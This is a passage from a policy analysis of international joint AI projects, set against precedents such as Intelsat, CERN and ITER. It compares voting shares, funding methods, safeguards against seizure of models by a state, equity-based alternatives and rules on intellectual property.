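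The parties signed interim agreements in August 1964. COMSAT would manage the system and hire other companies to build the satellites. Members would invest capital, pay for the service they used and receive a return on their investment. Their votes depended on their expected use, which negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States was the largest user, and it could also count long domestic calls to places such as Hawaii. It started with 60.1% of the votes, and a limit on the votes of new members guaranteed that it would keep at least 50.5%.

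The United States could therefore block anything, but on fourteen important matters it needed another 12.5 percentage points to pass a decision. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 points between them, so at least some Europeans had to agree. If the members were still deadlocked after 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5 points for matters such as budgets, contracts and launches, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice, the members took most decisions unanimously.

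Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and covered every inhabited continent by 1969, in time for the broadcast of the moon landing. The United States had obtained its favourable terms by promising to renegotiate them. Talks began in February 1969, and the new agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American share of the votes at 40%, moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat, and gave members a procedure for setting up separate systems.

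Domestic and regional satellites soon began to compete with Intelsat, and in the 1990s undersea cables took over much of its telephone business. Competition forced Intelsat to cut prices in rich countries. Because its rules banned price discrimination, it had to charge poor countries the same low prices, and the rich members became less willing to support it. The end of the Cold War also removed much of the American political interest in it. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

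### What Intelsat proves

Forethought treats Intelsat as proof that governments can jointly build a technology with commercial and strategic value, and that the strongest of them may prefer this to acting alone. The history supports both claims. The United States committed to an international system before consulting its allies, who had not seriously pressured it to do so.

But the United States had a reason that would not apply to AI in the same way. It wanted a propaganda victory in developing countries, and imposing a system on them would have spoiled the effect. Each country also had to build a ground station or let an American company build one, so even a small government could refuse to take part. An AI developer can sell to any country with an internet connection without installing anything there. The satellites were also less dangerous to share because armed forces used separate systems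 for secret communications, whereas a single AI model might write a hospital's letters and plan a cyberattack.

The allies are in one respect stronger today, because the United States could build satellites without foreign technology, but its AI industry needs Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese chip factories. Forethought thinks this could make an agreement more attractive to both sides, but adds that allies with more bargaining power might hold out for longer.

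The renegotiation would be hard to repeat. In 1964 everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the Europeans could accept poor terms and wait. The 2026 plan copies this arrangement, with a permanent settlement due by 2045, or within five years of AGI being developed if that comes sooner. If AGI increased the American lead, the allies would be bargaining when they were weakest.

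### The votes in the 2026 plan

Forethought would tie votes to ownership instead of use. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing. Later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23% in stages.

An ordinary decision needs a simple majority, so the United States could make it alone. A major decision needs two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). Major decisions include which company develops the models, what limits apply to the values it trains into them, and when to deploy a model or release its weights.

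Suppose the founders want to deploy a new model, and every share carries a vote. Together they have 67% of the votes, a third of a percentage point more than they need. If one of the eight smaller founders, with an average holding of 1.9%, voted against, the others would need support from later members or the countries in good standing. The United States could block the decision alone, because everyone else has only 48%. The eight smaller founders have too few votes to block it, at 15%, but any four of them could block it by refusing consent.

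This is close to the balance in Intelsat. In 1964 the United States needed 12.5 of the 39.9 points that other countries held, and here it would need 14.7 of 48. Both shares are a little under a third.

The balance changes if some shares carry no votes. Companies can buy part of the 23%, but only countries can vote. It is unclear whether the 10% for countries in good standing carries votes, because the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, and many of these countries would not be members. The table assumes the project counts only voting shares.

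| Shares without votes | US share of the votes | Share of all nine founders |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0% | 67.0% |
| The 10% for countries in good standing | 57.8% | 74.4% |
| The 23%, if companies buy all of it | 67.5% | 87.0% |
| Both | 77.6% | 100% |

The United States would have more than two-thirds of the votes by itself at the start, before anyone had bought the 23% of shares, and also if companies bought all of them. In either case, only the rule that six founders must consent would stop it from making major decisions alone. Forethought's draft treaty omits that rule, so another government that signed the draft as it stands could find that its vote never affected the outcome.

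Negotiators could instead measure two-thirds against all the equity, voting or not. This would protect the smaller founders, but it might give them too much power. If companies owned the 23% and the reserved 10% had no votes, the nine founders would have 67 percentage points and need 66.7. Any founder with more than a third of a point, as the Netherlands would surely have, could then block a major decision as easily as the United States could. It would be safer to keep the consent rule and put it in the treaty.

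### Whether the safeguards would hold

A voting rule protects the smaller members only while the United States obeys it. Forethought worries that the American government might take full control of the data centres once the project creates AGI, and suggests physical safeguards against this.

Half of the project's compute would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, so the United States could seize only the half on its own soil. That half would probably still be the most powerful cluster in the world. Forethought wants the project to train models with perhaps three or ten times as much compute as developers would otherwise use, and half of that is still 1.5 to five times as much. The allies could use their half to run models for their own hospitals and ministries, provided they had working copies of the weights.

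The leaders of all the founding countries would also have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. But a shutdown signal has to reach the machines, and soldiers who occupied a building could cut the cable. Chips that stopped working unless they regularly received permission would be harder to seize. Belfield describes a related method in which chips begin a training run only after every party has approved it with a cryptographic signature, but this hardware needs further development. Forethought leaves open whether one leader could use the switch alone. If so, any of nine governments could stop the project in a dispute, and so could a hacker who stole one leader's codes. If several leaders had to agree, the shutdown might come too late.

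Forethought proposes, "if technically feasible", to encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that decrypting them would require the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Cryptographers can already split a key among nine holders so that restoring it takes at least six of them, which would protect a stored model well. But chips have to use the decrypted weights whenever they train the model or answer a question. A service with millions of users would keep them in use all day in many buildings, and whoever ran those buildings would have many chances to copy them.

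Even if all these safeguards worked, the contractor's engineers would still know how they had trained the model. The contractor would probably be an American company. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told leaders at the G7 summit in June 2026 that his company "will be governed by the laws of the United States", according to Ya Libnan's *New global order* (2026). With those engineers and half of the compute, the United States could probably train a replacement. The safeguards would make a seizure slower, more expensive and harder to hide. This might be enough to deter an undecided government, but it could not guarantee that the allies would still have a frontier model a year later.

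Belfield's partnership would give allies less protection. The clusters would be in the United States, guarded by its security agencies, and the American government would make the final decisions. Allies could object, or withdraw their money and cooperation. Withdrawal would be a serious threat while the project was still raising money and ordering chips, but a much weaker one after it had trained the model.

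### Why the United States might join

A joint project would spread the cost. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, far more than the $38 billion for 2030 implied by the Oxford Martin group's trend. If the countries in good standing received their 10% free and everyone else paid in proportion to their shares, the United States would pay about $578 billion of the trillion, the other founders $167 billion and later buyers $256 billion. But the American government now pays for very little frontier development, because companies do it. Cost-sharing would attract the government only if the companies ran out of money or it wanted to take over the work for some other reason.

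Besides money, allies could promise the project priority access to their chips and chipmaking equipment, and refuse to supply its rivals. Foreign researchers might be more willing to join a project that no single country owned. Belfield adds that China would have less reason to fear a surprise attack, since the United States would find it hard to persuade its allies and companies to support one in secret.

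Forethought proposes that the allies form a coalition before approaching Washington, as the Europeans did in the 1960s, so that they could also make threats. They might threaten to withhold equipment, sell it to China, close their markets to American AI or start a rival project. Some might even threaten cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. Forethought admits that such threats are far from likely today, but thinks they would become more plausible if governments believed that AGI was close and that they might lose all power to the country that built it. Even then, Japan and South Korea would find it hard to threaten the United States, because it defends them.

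American policy in 2026 offers little support for a joint project. Scott (2026), in *G7 Summit Set to Kick Off Amidst Allies' Widening Rift*, describes an executive order of 2 June that aimed to preserve American dominance and set out national security measures for advanced models without mandatory rules for developers. Forethought's plan would serve that aim in one sense, because the United States would control the only frontier project in the member countries. But it would also stop Google or OpenAI from training a frontier model without the project's permission. An administration that had just avoided imposing much lighter rules would be unlikely to accept that restriction.

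The order that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 came ten days later. Andrea Renda, of the Centre for European Policy Studies, told Fortune (2026) that the other six G7 members were "quite annoyed and upset". The episode made a binding agreement more valuable to allies, but it also showed how little notice they might get if the United States broke one.

### The coalition proposed at the G7 summit

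The heads of the leading AI companies met the G7 leaders for lunch at Évian-les-Bains, France, on 17 June 2026, while the order was still in force. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind asked for an American-led coalition to shape international rules and standards. Amodei wanted the countries to cooperate on access to frontier models and on a chip and component trade that excluded China, according to The Indian Express's *AI industry leaders at G7 Summit call for US-led coalition*. Altman asked for an international forum that would agree on standards for testing models and give impartial advice on their risks.

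The idea had some political support, but nobody made a binding commitment. Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026) reports that President Trump and senior officials discussed an American-led effort to coordinate standards. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly agreed that the United States could lead a coalition.

A coalition of this kind would set rules and arrange access but would not build a model. Its members would get no equity, no votes on development and no weights. The summit also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, which iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* describes as covering countries or companies that could use advanced American models to strengthen their cyber defences. Nine days later, the Commerce Department exempted its first trusted partners from the order, and they were all American organisations.

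An American-led coalition looks like a better deal for the United States than "Intelsat for AGI", because the country could gain its allies' cooperation on chips and keep full control of the models. The companies would gain customers abroad and avoid becoming contractors to a government monopoly, so their support for such a coalition is weak evidence that they would support a joint laboratory.

President Macron of France gave Washington a commercial reason to offer more, arguing that nobody would pay for American models if they feared being cut off at any moment. This is a good argument, but a firm promise of uninterrupted service might satisfy most customers, and the United States could make that promise without sharing ownership.

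The allies have kept other options open. On his way to the summit, Carney said the loss of Anthropic's models showed a need to "build out and diversify" (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*). Earlier that month, the EU and Canada had both announced plans for more AI infrastructure of their own. At an event in Ottawa in the week of the summit, an unnamed policy advocate claimed that staff at American AI companies did not regard their government as a reliable partner and wanted middle powers to act (BetaKit, *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*). The claim is anonymous and second-hand, so it is weak evidence about the companies, but it does suggest that some people who advise allied governments would be wary of a project under American control.

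### Concentrated power, delay and leaks

Belfield compares a private, a national and an allied project on seven qualities. He ranks the allied project first on five of them, including legitimacy and safety, but second on security and last on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgement, and critics could dispute several of them.

One dispute is whether a joint project would concentrate too much power. Belfield estimates that the partnership he proposes could reduce the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to one. A single project could abuse its position, and any mistake in its approach to training would affect everyone. He replies that training costs are already limiting the frontier to a few very large companies. Forethought wants a monopoly, at least for a short time, so that the project can pause for months at a dangerous point without a rival overtaking it. It also argues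 that a coalition of democracies is less likely than a single country to become a dictatorship, because its members fear one another and will demand checks. This is a good reason to prefer a joint project to an American government project, which would be just as concentrated and have no foreign checks. It is a weaker reason to prefer a joint project to regulated private companies, because a customer refused by one company can go to another. Forethought lists concentrated power among its main doubts about its plan.

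Delay is the most practical objection. The F-35 programme was notorious for late deliveries and rising costs, and an AI project that ran two years late would have missed several generations of models. Forethought tries to avoid this by hiring existing developers, starting with a few founders and letting the United States settle ordinary matters alone. Governments can move fast, as they did with Intelsat. They signed the interim agreements two years after the act of Congress, and Intelsat launched a satellite eight months later. But COMSAT had ordered that satellite before the governments signed, and the later agreements took four years to negotiate and bring into force. Belfield's pilot would have a similar problem, because private developers would be training on the current generation of chips while its members waited for the next.

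The risk of leaks grows with the number of countries involved. Klaus Fuchs, a British citizen who worked on the American atomic bomb, passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. Belfield points out that several other atomic spies were American, and that the United States already shares very sensitive intelligence and military technology with its allies. When he wrote, no AI company's security was likely to stop a criminal gang, let alone a hostile state, so a government-protected project could be safer than the companies even with more member countries.

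That protection might require staff to accept intrusive vetting, work in windowless rooms and ask permission to travel. Belfield expects this to slow research and discourage recruits. Tight security also conflicts with the safeguards against an American seizure. Belfield would keep the clusters in the United States, where its security agencies can guard them, while Forethought would spread them over several countries, each of which a foreign intelligence service could try to penetrate. Many secure government facilities admit only their own country's citizens. If the American sites applied that rule, the allies' researchers could not enter laboratories their countries were paying for.

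## Who pays and who decides

A joint laboratory needs billions of dollars before it has anything to sell, and whoever supplies the money will expect a say in how the laboratory spends it. Intelsat's members tied votes to ownership. Most international research projects have used other methods, which affect who controls a project, how fast it moves, and how long its members stay.

### Ways to raise the money

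| Method | Control | Speed | Staying power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash contributions scaled to national income | Often one vote per country, whatever it pays | Slow to agree, then predictable | Strong if a treaty commits members for years |
| Contributions in kind (equipment, buildings or staff) | Each member controls the part it supplies | Slow, because one late part can hold up the rest | Strong, because members have jobs at home to protect |
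| Equity (shares in the project) | Votes usually follow shares | Quick under ordinary company law | Depends on whether owners will invest again |
| Repayable launch aid | Lenders set conditions, managers do the rest | Fairly quick once governments agree | Weak if every new model needs a new loan |
| Customer revenue | Managers decide, but must please paying users | Slow, since nobody pays until there is a product | Strong only while the product sells |
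| Private co-investment | Companies bargain for rights or board seats | Quick | Lasts while companies expect a profit |

Launch aid, which European governments gave Airbus, is a loan that the borrower repays through a levy on each sale. If the product fails, the governments lose most of their money. An AI laboratory would have to repay much faster than Airbus did, perhaps within a year, before its model was outdated. Suppose it borrowed the $6.6 billion that a leading training run may cost in 2028 and repaid $1 for every million tokens it sold. To repay the loan in a year, it would need about 460 million customers who used the model as heavily as those in the earlier example of joint buying.

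### CERN and payment by national income

CERN's member states pay in proportion to their net national income. Germany, the largest economy among them, pays about a fifth of the budget. Each of the roughly 25 members has one vote on the governing council, so small countries can outvote those that pay most of the budget. The large countries can accept this because CERN publishes its results, and they seldom lose anything of military or commercial value when they are outvoted. They would be less willing to be outvoted on who may use a model that finds flaws in banking software.

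The scale follows published statistics, so members don't have to renegotiate their shares each year. But they can still cut the total. In 1996 Germany, which was paying for reunification, pressed for savings, and the members reduced their contributions by 7.5% for the following year and by slightly more after that. In 2001 a review found that CERN's new accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, would cost about 480 million Swiss francs more than the planned 2.6 billion. The overrun and the smaller budget delayed completion from 2005 to 2007, and CERN had to borrow €300 million from the European Investment Bank.

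This delay did limited harm because the United States had cancelled its own larger collider in 1993 and no rival was about to finish a similar machine. A delay could do more harm to an AI laboratory, which would have several rivals about to finish similar systems.

### ITER and payment in kind

Seven partners are building the fusion reactor ITER in southern France. The EU is responsible for about 45% of the construction, and China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States for about 9% each. The partners provide around nine-tenths of their contributions as components rather than cash. Each partner pays its own manufacturers, receives credit at a value fixed in advance, and covers any overrun itself. A government can easily defend this spending, since the money goes to factories at home whose engineers learn to build part of a reactor. However, nobody knows exactly what ITER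 costs, because not all partners report what they spend.

When the partners signed their agreement in 2006, they expected the reactor to cost about €5 billion and start in 2016. Under the schedule that ITER's managers presented in 2024, research will begin in 2034, and most cost estimates now exceed €20 billion. Some of the delay would have happened under any arrangement because fusion is difficult, but parts made on different continents also have to fit together. Europe and South Korea are making the nine sections of the steel vessel that will hold the hot fuel. After the first Korean sections arrived, engineers found that the edges differed too much from the design to be welded reliably, and repairs delayed assembly.

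Even when members contribute in kind, a legislature can still refuse to pay. For 2008, the US Congress approved about $11 million of the $160 million requested for ITER. The project survived because the United States remained a partner and later resumed its payments, but ITER's managers could not rely on the American schedule.

A collaborative could use this method more safely than ITER, because chips have a market price and a member could contribute a complete data centre. The method would work less well if every member insisted on hosting a small data centre. Juijn, Pataki and colleagues warn in *CERN for AI* (2024) that chips have to exchange data at high speed during a large training run, so scattering them across all the participating countries would waste much of their capacity.

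### The demand for a fair return

Governments that pay in cash often want the money back as contracts. The European Space Agency (ESA) has a rule for this, called fair return or geographical return. A country that provides 10% of the money and whose companies win 8% of the contracts has a return of 0.8, and the agency tries to distribute work so that each country's return is close to 1. The rule has helped persuade smaller countries to pay for rockets and satellites that they could not have built alone.

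Under this rule, the agency sometimes passes over the best supplier. In his 2024 report on Europe's competitiveness, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, recommended phasing out the rule because it splits up supply chains and duplicates capacity. Tan and colleagues reject national quotas in the "Airbus for AI" for much the same reason.

CERN has a cheaper way to spread contracts among its members. It normally buys from the lowest bidder that meets the specification. If that bidder comes from a country that already wins plenty of work, a company from a country that wins too little may take the contract by matching the price, provided its own bid was within 20% of the lowest. CERN still pays only the lowest price, but members have no guarantee that contracts will return the money they put in. A collaborative could copy this for buildings and maintenance, where many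 firms can do the work.

### Dividing a $20.6 billion cluster

The table shows two ways that eight of the ten countries proposed as founders of the "Airbus for AI" could split the cost if they bought a leading computing cluster in 2028, which the Oxford Martin group projects would cost $20.6 billion. It divides the cost equally and then by national income, using gross domestic product (GDP) as a stand-in, with the International Monetary Fund's October 2025 estimates for that year.

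| Country | GDP ($ trillion) | Equal share ($ billion) | Share by income ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 5.01 | 2.58 | 4.43 |
| Japan | 4.28 | 2.58 | 3.78 |
| United Kingdom | 3.96 | 2.58 | 3.50 |
| France | 3.36 | 2.58 | 2.97 |
| Canada | 2.28 | 2.58 | 2.02 |
| Spain | 1.89 | 2.58 | 1.67 |
| South Korea | 1.86 | 2.58 | 1.64 |
| Sweden | 0.66 | 2.58 | 0.58 |

An equal split would cost Sweden 0.39% of its GDP and Germany only 0.05%. Under the income scale, each country would pay about 0.09%. The income scale is easier for Sweden but makes the project depend more on its largest members. If Japan withdrew, the other seven would have to cover another $3.78 billion, and Germany's share would rise to $5.43 billion.

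Dividing the votes raises the same difficulty. With one vote per country, Sweden would have an eighth of the votes while contributing less than 3% of the money. If votes were proportional to payment and major decisions needed a two-thirds majority, Germany and France could together block any major decision, because they would hold 36% of the votes. One compromise would be to divide half the votes equally and half in proportion to payment. Germany would then have 17% of the votes and Sweden 7.7%, and no two countries could block a major decision alone.

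### The Centre for Future Generations' CERN for AI

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has published one of the most detailed plans for a European laboratory. Juijn and colleagues (2024) estimated its size and cost, and *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) sets out how it would operate. The laboratory would aim to build trustworthy general-purpose AI, which both reports treat as an unsolved scientific problem. Juijn and colleagues do not expect Europe to beat American companies by using the same methods. They would divide the money among three to ten research programmes, including some on neglected approaches, while still training large models for European users.

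The laboratory would have a single "talent hub", in a city where researchers from many countries would want to live, and between one and five compute hubs, which need land and a steady supply of electricity more than they need restaurants. Juijn and colleagues put the cost at €31.5 billion over three years:

- €13 billion for about 200,000 GB200 "superchips" from Nvidia, each of which contains two AI chips
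- €6.5 billion for buildings, cooling and other physical infrastructure
- €5 billion for the equipment that connects the chips
- €4.5 billion for 3,000 staff, at an average of €500,000 each per year
- €1.5 billion for energy
- €1 billion for maintenance, governance and other operations

The energy figure looks too high, since the stated assumptions about power use and price give about €0.9 billion, but the difference barely affects the total. The estimate's age is a more serious problem. It dates from 2024 and, per year, comes to about a tenth of what Leicht now thinks a serious attempt would need. Diverse research might succeed on that budget, but the laboratory would struggle to match the leading American models by 2026 or later, which was the hope for its computers in the 2024 report.

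Members could not expect a full fair return from this budget. Nvidia is American, and much of the connecting equipment would probably come from American companies too. If all €18 billion for chips and connections left the member countries, only €13.5 billion, or 43% of the budget, could return to them as wages and contracts. Most members would not get a hub either. The Centre for Future Generations proposes two kinds of programme, which would partly address this. In-house teams would handle sensitive work and large training runs, while other programmes would pay universities and companies across Europe, following the model of the American defence research agency DARPA.

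#### Where the €31.5 billion would come from

Juijn and colleagues consider it unrealistic to fund the laboratory entirely by reallocating the EU's existing budget. At €10.5 billion a year, it would cost about three-quarters as much as Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme. Member states could borrow together, as they agreed to do during the Covid-19 pandemic with a loan of more than €700 billion, but they would need a plan to repay the new debt. Otherwise the Commission, national governments and companies would have to pool their money.

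The 2025 blueprint separates core funding, which the laboratory would need at the start, from less predictable income later. Core funding would come from the EU budget, member governments and selected companies, and countries that hosted a hub might pay for its infrastructure. Later income would include company money for particular programmes, fees for licensing models, and rent from spare computing capacity. This order is sensible because a new laboratory has no models to license and no computing capacity to spare. But the blueprint gives no amounts for any of these sources, so a finance minister cannot tell whether the plan would require €500 million or €5 billion.

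The chips would also need replacing after about four years, soon after the first three-year budget ran out. The Centre points to the original CERN, whose members commit to paying for at least seven years before they can withdraw. A similar commitment to an AI laboratory would last through one replacement of its chips, though nobody could say in advance how much that would cost.

#### Members, boards and directors

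The founding members would be the countries of the EU and the European Economic Area, plus Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Full members would pay substantially more than partial members, and would get votes and access to the most sensitive models. Partial members could use cloud-based products and join less sensitive research. Major strategic decisions, such as admitting new kinds of members, could require a supermajority of all full members and another of the founders, so that later members could not take control.

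Each full member would nominate one person to a Member Representative Board, who would need approval by a supermajority vote. The board would consist of political representatives, because Petropoulos and colleagues think a board of supposedly neutral scientists would only drive political influence behind the scenes. Voting power could depend partly on investment, major decisions could require a weighted supermajority, and the European Commission might get a seat to break ties. The board would appoint the executive director and approve the largest training projects and model releases, but stay out of daily management. The executive director could hire and dismiss the heads of research, infrastructure, security and operations.

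Two expert boards would advise the politicians. The Mission Alignment Board would audit the laboratory's main strategic choices and publish part of its findings, without interference from the managers. It would also draft a plan for changing the institution's rules as AI became more powerful. The Scaling and Deployment Board would advise on whether to enlarge programmes or release models, and would check that the laboratory followed its safety and security rules.

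This division gives politicians the decisions that voters would care about without making researchers ask 30 governments before each experiment. But the checks are weaker than they appear, because the Scaling and Deployment Board would help write and enforce the safety rules, then audit how well they worked. A separate auditor would be more likely to admit that the rules had failed. The two boards could also do no more than advise the governments on a release, and no outside body would formally oversee those governments.

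#### The case for a Joint Undertaking

The Centre asked The Good Lobby, a non-profit organisation, to compare the legal forms of six institutions, including CERN and the European Research Council. It recommended a Joint Undertaking, a type of public-private research body that the EU can create under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Such a body can take public and private money, do research and sell products, share profits if its board agrees, and admit countries outside the EU. It can set its own pay and hiring conditions. A new treaty organisation like CERN could do many of these things, but governments would need years to negotiate and ratify the treaty.

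The main evidence that such a body could be set up quickly is the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which buys and runs shared European supercomputers. It became operational ten months after it was proposed, but the Commission ran it for almost two years after that, until September 2020. It also struggled to hire, recruiting only 21 additional people in 2023, for a total of 36. It blamed a shortage of administrative staff and suitable experts. The Centre adds that EuroHPC had chosen restrictive hiring conditions and nationality requirements that the law did not require. A CERN for AI could avoid those, but it would need more than 80 times as many people.

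This legal form would also put members outside the EU at a disadvantage. EU ministers adopt the regulation that creates a Joint Undertaking and can later amend it. Britain, Switzerland and Canada would have seats on the board but no vote on that regulation. Their participation would probably also depend on their association with EU research programmes, and Switzerland lost its full association for several years after 2021 during a wider dispute with the EU. A separate agreement guaranteeing these members' rights would reduce this risk, but would sacrifice some of the speed that makes a Joint Undertaking attractive.

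### What private partners would want

A collaborative would need companies' knowledge as well as their money. Juijn and colleagues expect the person in charge of building the compute hubs would have to come from a large technology company, because few people elsewhere have run anything similar.

Different companies would want different things in return. A data-centre operator might offer a low long-term price to win a government-backed customer that is unlikely to go bankrupt. A drug company might invest at the start in exchange for a secure place to run AI on confidential research. A company that funded a programme would expect some of the rights to its results, and a model developer would probably want to sell whatever it helped to build.

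The public members should keep control of decisions in which a partner has money at stake. A cloud company with a vote on the board, for example, could help decide whether the laboratory builds its own data centre or rents one from a cloud company. The Centre would therefore give companies only an advisory role. Because advisers can still influence decisions, members would also need rules requiring them to declare their interests and barring any company from bidding for a contract whose specification it helped write. Chile's task force with OpenAI prompted a similar objection.

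If a partner charged for its actual costs, auditors would need access to its accounts. Open tenders would help keep prices down, but each one could take months. Instead of holding one for every purchase, the laboratory could approve several suppliers once, under common terms, and then ask them for quick offers when it needed more chips or electricity.

Safety is another source of conflict. Juijn and colleagues warn that some companies might sacrifice trustworthiness to develop AI faster. Governments also have conflicts of interest, since each may favour projects that help its own industries. This is one reason the blueprint keeps the member board away from individual programmes.

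The 2024 report suggests that much of the money could come from the private sector, which is hard to reconcile with the 2025 blueprint's proposal to give companies no executive power. A company might give €50 million for a research programme on those terms, but one asked for €5 billion would almost certainly want a vote, or at least a veto over the use of its own technology. If governments want to keep all the votes, they should expect to provide most of the money.

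### Buying shares instead of building a laboratory

The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks the world might do better without a joint body. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he proposes that private companies keep developing AI under the laws of their host country, while people, funds and governments around the world buy shares in them. The host government would promise not to seize the companies or force foreigners to sell, and the companies could place some data centres abroad to make seizure harder. He says this is close to what already happens and does not claim to be strongly convinced of it. He wants the model spelled out so that people can compare it with a CERN or an Intelsat for AI.

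The proposal avoids several difficulties of a joint laboratory. Investors would supply the money, so governments would need no new budget. Company law already exists, so nobody would have to negotiate a treaty. Rich and powerful shareholders in many countries would have a personal reason to oppose nationalisation. Bostrom also thinks a company could guard its secrets better than a laboratory with staff from around the world.

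Bostrom argues that share ownership would be fairer than an American government project, which would exclude the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one person has everything). He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for world share ownership and 0.96 for a project owned equally by all Americans. This is a fair argument against nationalisation but has little bearing on a collaborative. Bostrom accepts that a United Nations project could include more people than his model, though he doubts that powerful governments would pay for it.

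#### How much control a share would give

Bostrom suggests that companies might sell several classes of shares, for example with 1, 10 or 1,000 votes per share. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares. The others might go only to citizens of countries that accepted common rules on AI, or to founders. He also mentions a possible 20% limit on any one country's holdings.

Suppose a company issued 100 million shares with one vote each and 1 million with 1,000 votes each, all with the same right to profits. A country that bought 20 million of the ordinary shares would receive 19.8% of the profits but have only 1.8% of the votes. Founders who wanted foreign money without foreign control could easily use this arrangement, though companies could choose less extreme numbers and Bostrom would ideally distribute votes widely too. The US government can also already limit foreign investors' votes and access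 to information in sensitive companies.

Even a large block of votes would not guarantee access. Bostrom acknowledges that the host government might restrict the sale of AI abroad, in which case foreign shareholders would still earn money from a product they were not allowed to use.

#### Singapore's shares in Anthropic

In February 2026, Anthropic raised $30 billion in a round led by GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, and the American firm Coatue (Anthropic, 2026; The Decoder, *Anthropic raises $30 billion, pushing valuation to $380 billion*). MGX, an investment fund based in Abu Dhabi, was among the co-leaders. In May, GIC co-led another round, in which MGX and Temasek, Singapore's other state investor, also took part (GIC, 2026). That round raised $65 billion and valued Anthropic at $965 billion (TechNode Global, 2026).

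The US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came weeks later. Anthropic described no exception for its shareholders' countries. A foreign investor could not have kept access by sending employees to San Francisco, because the order applied there too. National Law Review called the order the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

If Anthropic issued few other shares between the two rounds, each share bought in February had more than doubled in value on paper by May. The case does not prove that shares can never help an investor get access, because the two funds presumably invested for profit and nothing suggests that they had asked for access in return. A large investor could try to negotiate a separate supply contract with the company, but the government order would have applied to that contract as it did to any other customer's.

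Share income could still help a country that loses jobs or tax revenue to foreign AI companies. It would be a kind of insurance, though most company tax would go to the host country before foreign shareholders received their profits. Shares are an expensive way to obtain a service for hospitals and schools. At May's valuation, 1% of Anthropic would have cost $9.65 billion, nearly half the price of the 2028 cluster. At today's list prices, that would pay for about ten years of the service for ten million people in the earlier example.

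## Who owns the models and the know-how

Singapore's state investors own part of Anthropic but have no right to a copy of its models. A government that helped pay for a joint laboratory would expect more, and the founding agreement would have to specify how much. The agreement would need separate rules for the model, the code and data used to build it, and what the engineers learned while training it, because the law protects each differently.

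### What there is to own

- A patent lets its holder stop others from using an invention, usually for up to 20 years. In return, the holder has to publish how the invention works.
- Copyright protects the text of the training code. A rival can't copy the code, but may write a different program that does the same job.
- Training data has many owners. A laboratory may have permission to train on a newspaper's archive or a hospital's records but no right to pass them on to member countries.
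- Model weights are hard to classify. Copyright generally protects the work of human authors, while a computer calculates the weights, so developers rely mainly on contracts and on keeping the file secret.
- A trade secret is valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep confidential. In AI this includes the mixture of training data, the settings for a long training run and the record of experiments that failed.

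A country could therefore own a copy of the weights without owning what it would need to train a successor.

### Why developers prefer secrets to patents

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says frontier developers rely on trade secrets because they want to avoid revealing crucial technical information. A patent would publish the method, and its owner would struggle to catch anyone who used it without permission. Rivals train models inside their own data centres, and outsiders can seldom tell from a finished model how it was made. In addition, a patent application often takes two years or more, by which time developers may have moved on to another method.

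Secrets are much harder to share than patents, however. A patent holder can license an invention to twenty countries and sue any that break the terms, without losing the patent, but a trade secret loses its value for everyone as soon as one holder leaks it. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it in a given year. If 30 people know it, the chance of at least one leak is about 3%. If 300 people know it, 30 from each of ten countries, the chance is about 26%. The real risk could be higher, because a foreign intelligence service would look for the country with the weakest security.

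An agreement to share secrets can also miss the most valuable ones if nobody has written them down. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006), which sets the terms for ITER's seven partners, has a definition of intellectual property that can include know-how and trade secrets, but only if they are documented. An engineer's sense that a training run is about to fail would not count. A collaborative could require its partners to write down their methods and teach them to other members' staff, though complete written instructions would be easier to steal.

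### Background and foreground property

Background intellectual property is what a partner brings to a project, and foreground intellectual property is what the project creates. Most partners will join only if they keep their background property and can use the foreground property.

Intelsat took very few rights. Under Article 17 of the INTELSAT operating agreement, contractors kept ownership of the inventions they made while working for it. Intelsat could see these inventions without paying, and could let its members use them free of charge in its satellites and connected ground stations. Anyone who wanted to use an invention for another purpose had to agree on fair and reasonable terms with its owner. Intelsat could demand access to a contractor's other intellectual property only where it needed this to use those inventions, and had to pay for it on fair terms.

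ITER's rules give members more rights over intellectual property. A member or contractor that creates something may own it in every country, but the member must tell the other members about it and give them an irrevocable, royalty-free licence to use it in publicly funded fusion research. For other uses, members share their intellectual property through licences or commercial arrangements whose terms depend on the purpose, according to the ITER Organization. Members must also identify any background intellectual property they use and declare what they generate, according to a presentation by the ITER Organization (2013).

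Fusion for Energy, the EU agency that provides Europe's share of ITER, has a model contract with a joint-ownership option. Under that option, the contractor must promptly report any foreground property, which it owns jointly with the agency. A separate agreement sets out what each owner may do with it. The contract encourages, but does not require, the contractor to offer commercial licences for background property built into its goods.

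Free use for the project's own purpose is easy to define when a project runs satellites or researches fusion, but much harder when it builds a general-purpose model. If members could use the model free of charge for public services, they would still have to decide whether that included a private hospital treating publicly funded patients, or a software company working for a tax office. A collaborative would need to list the free uses and have someone settle disputes about the rest.

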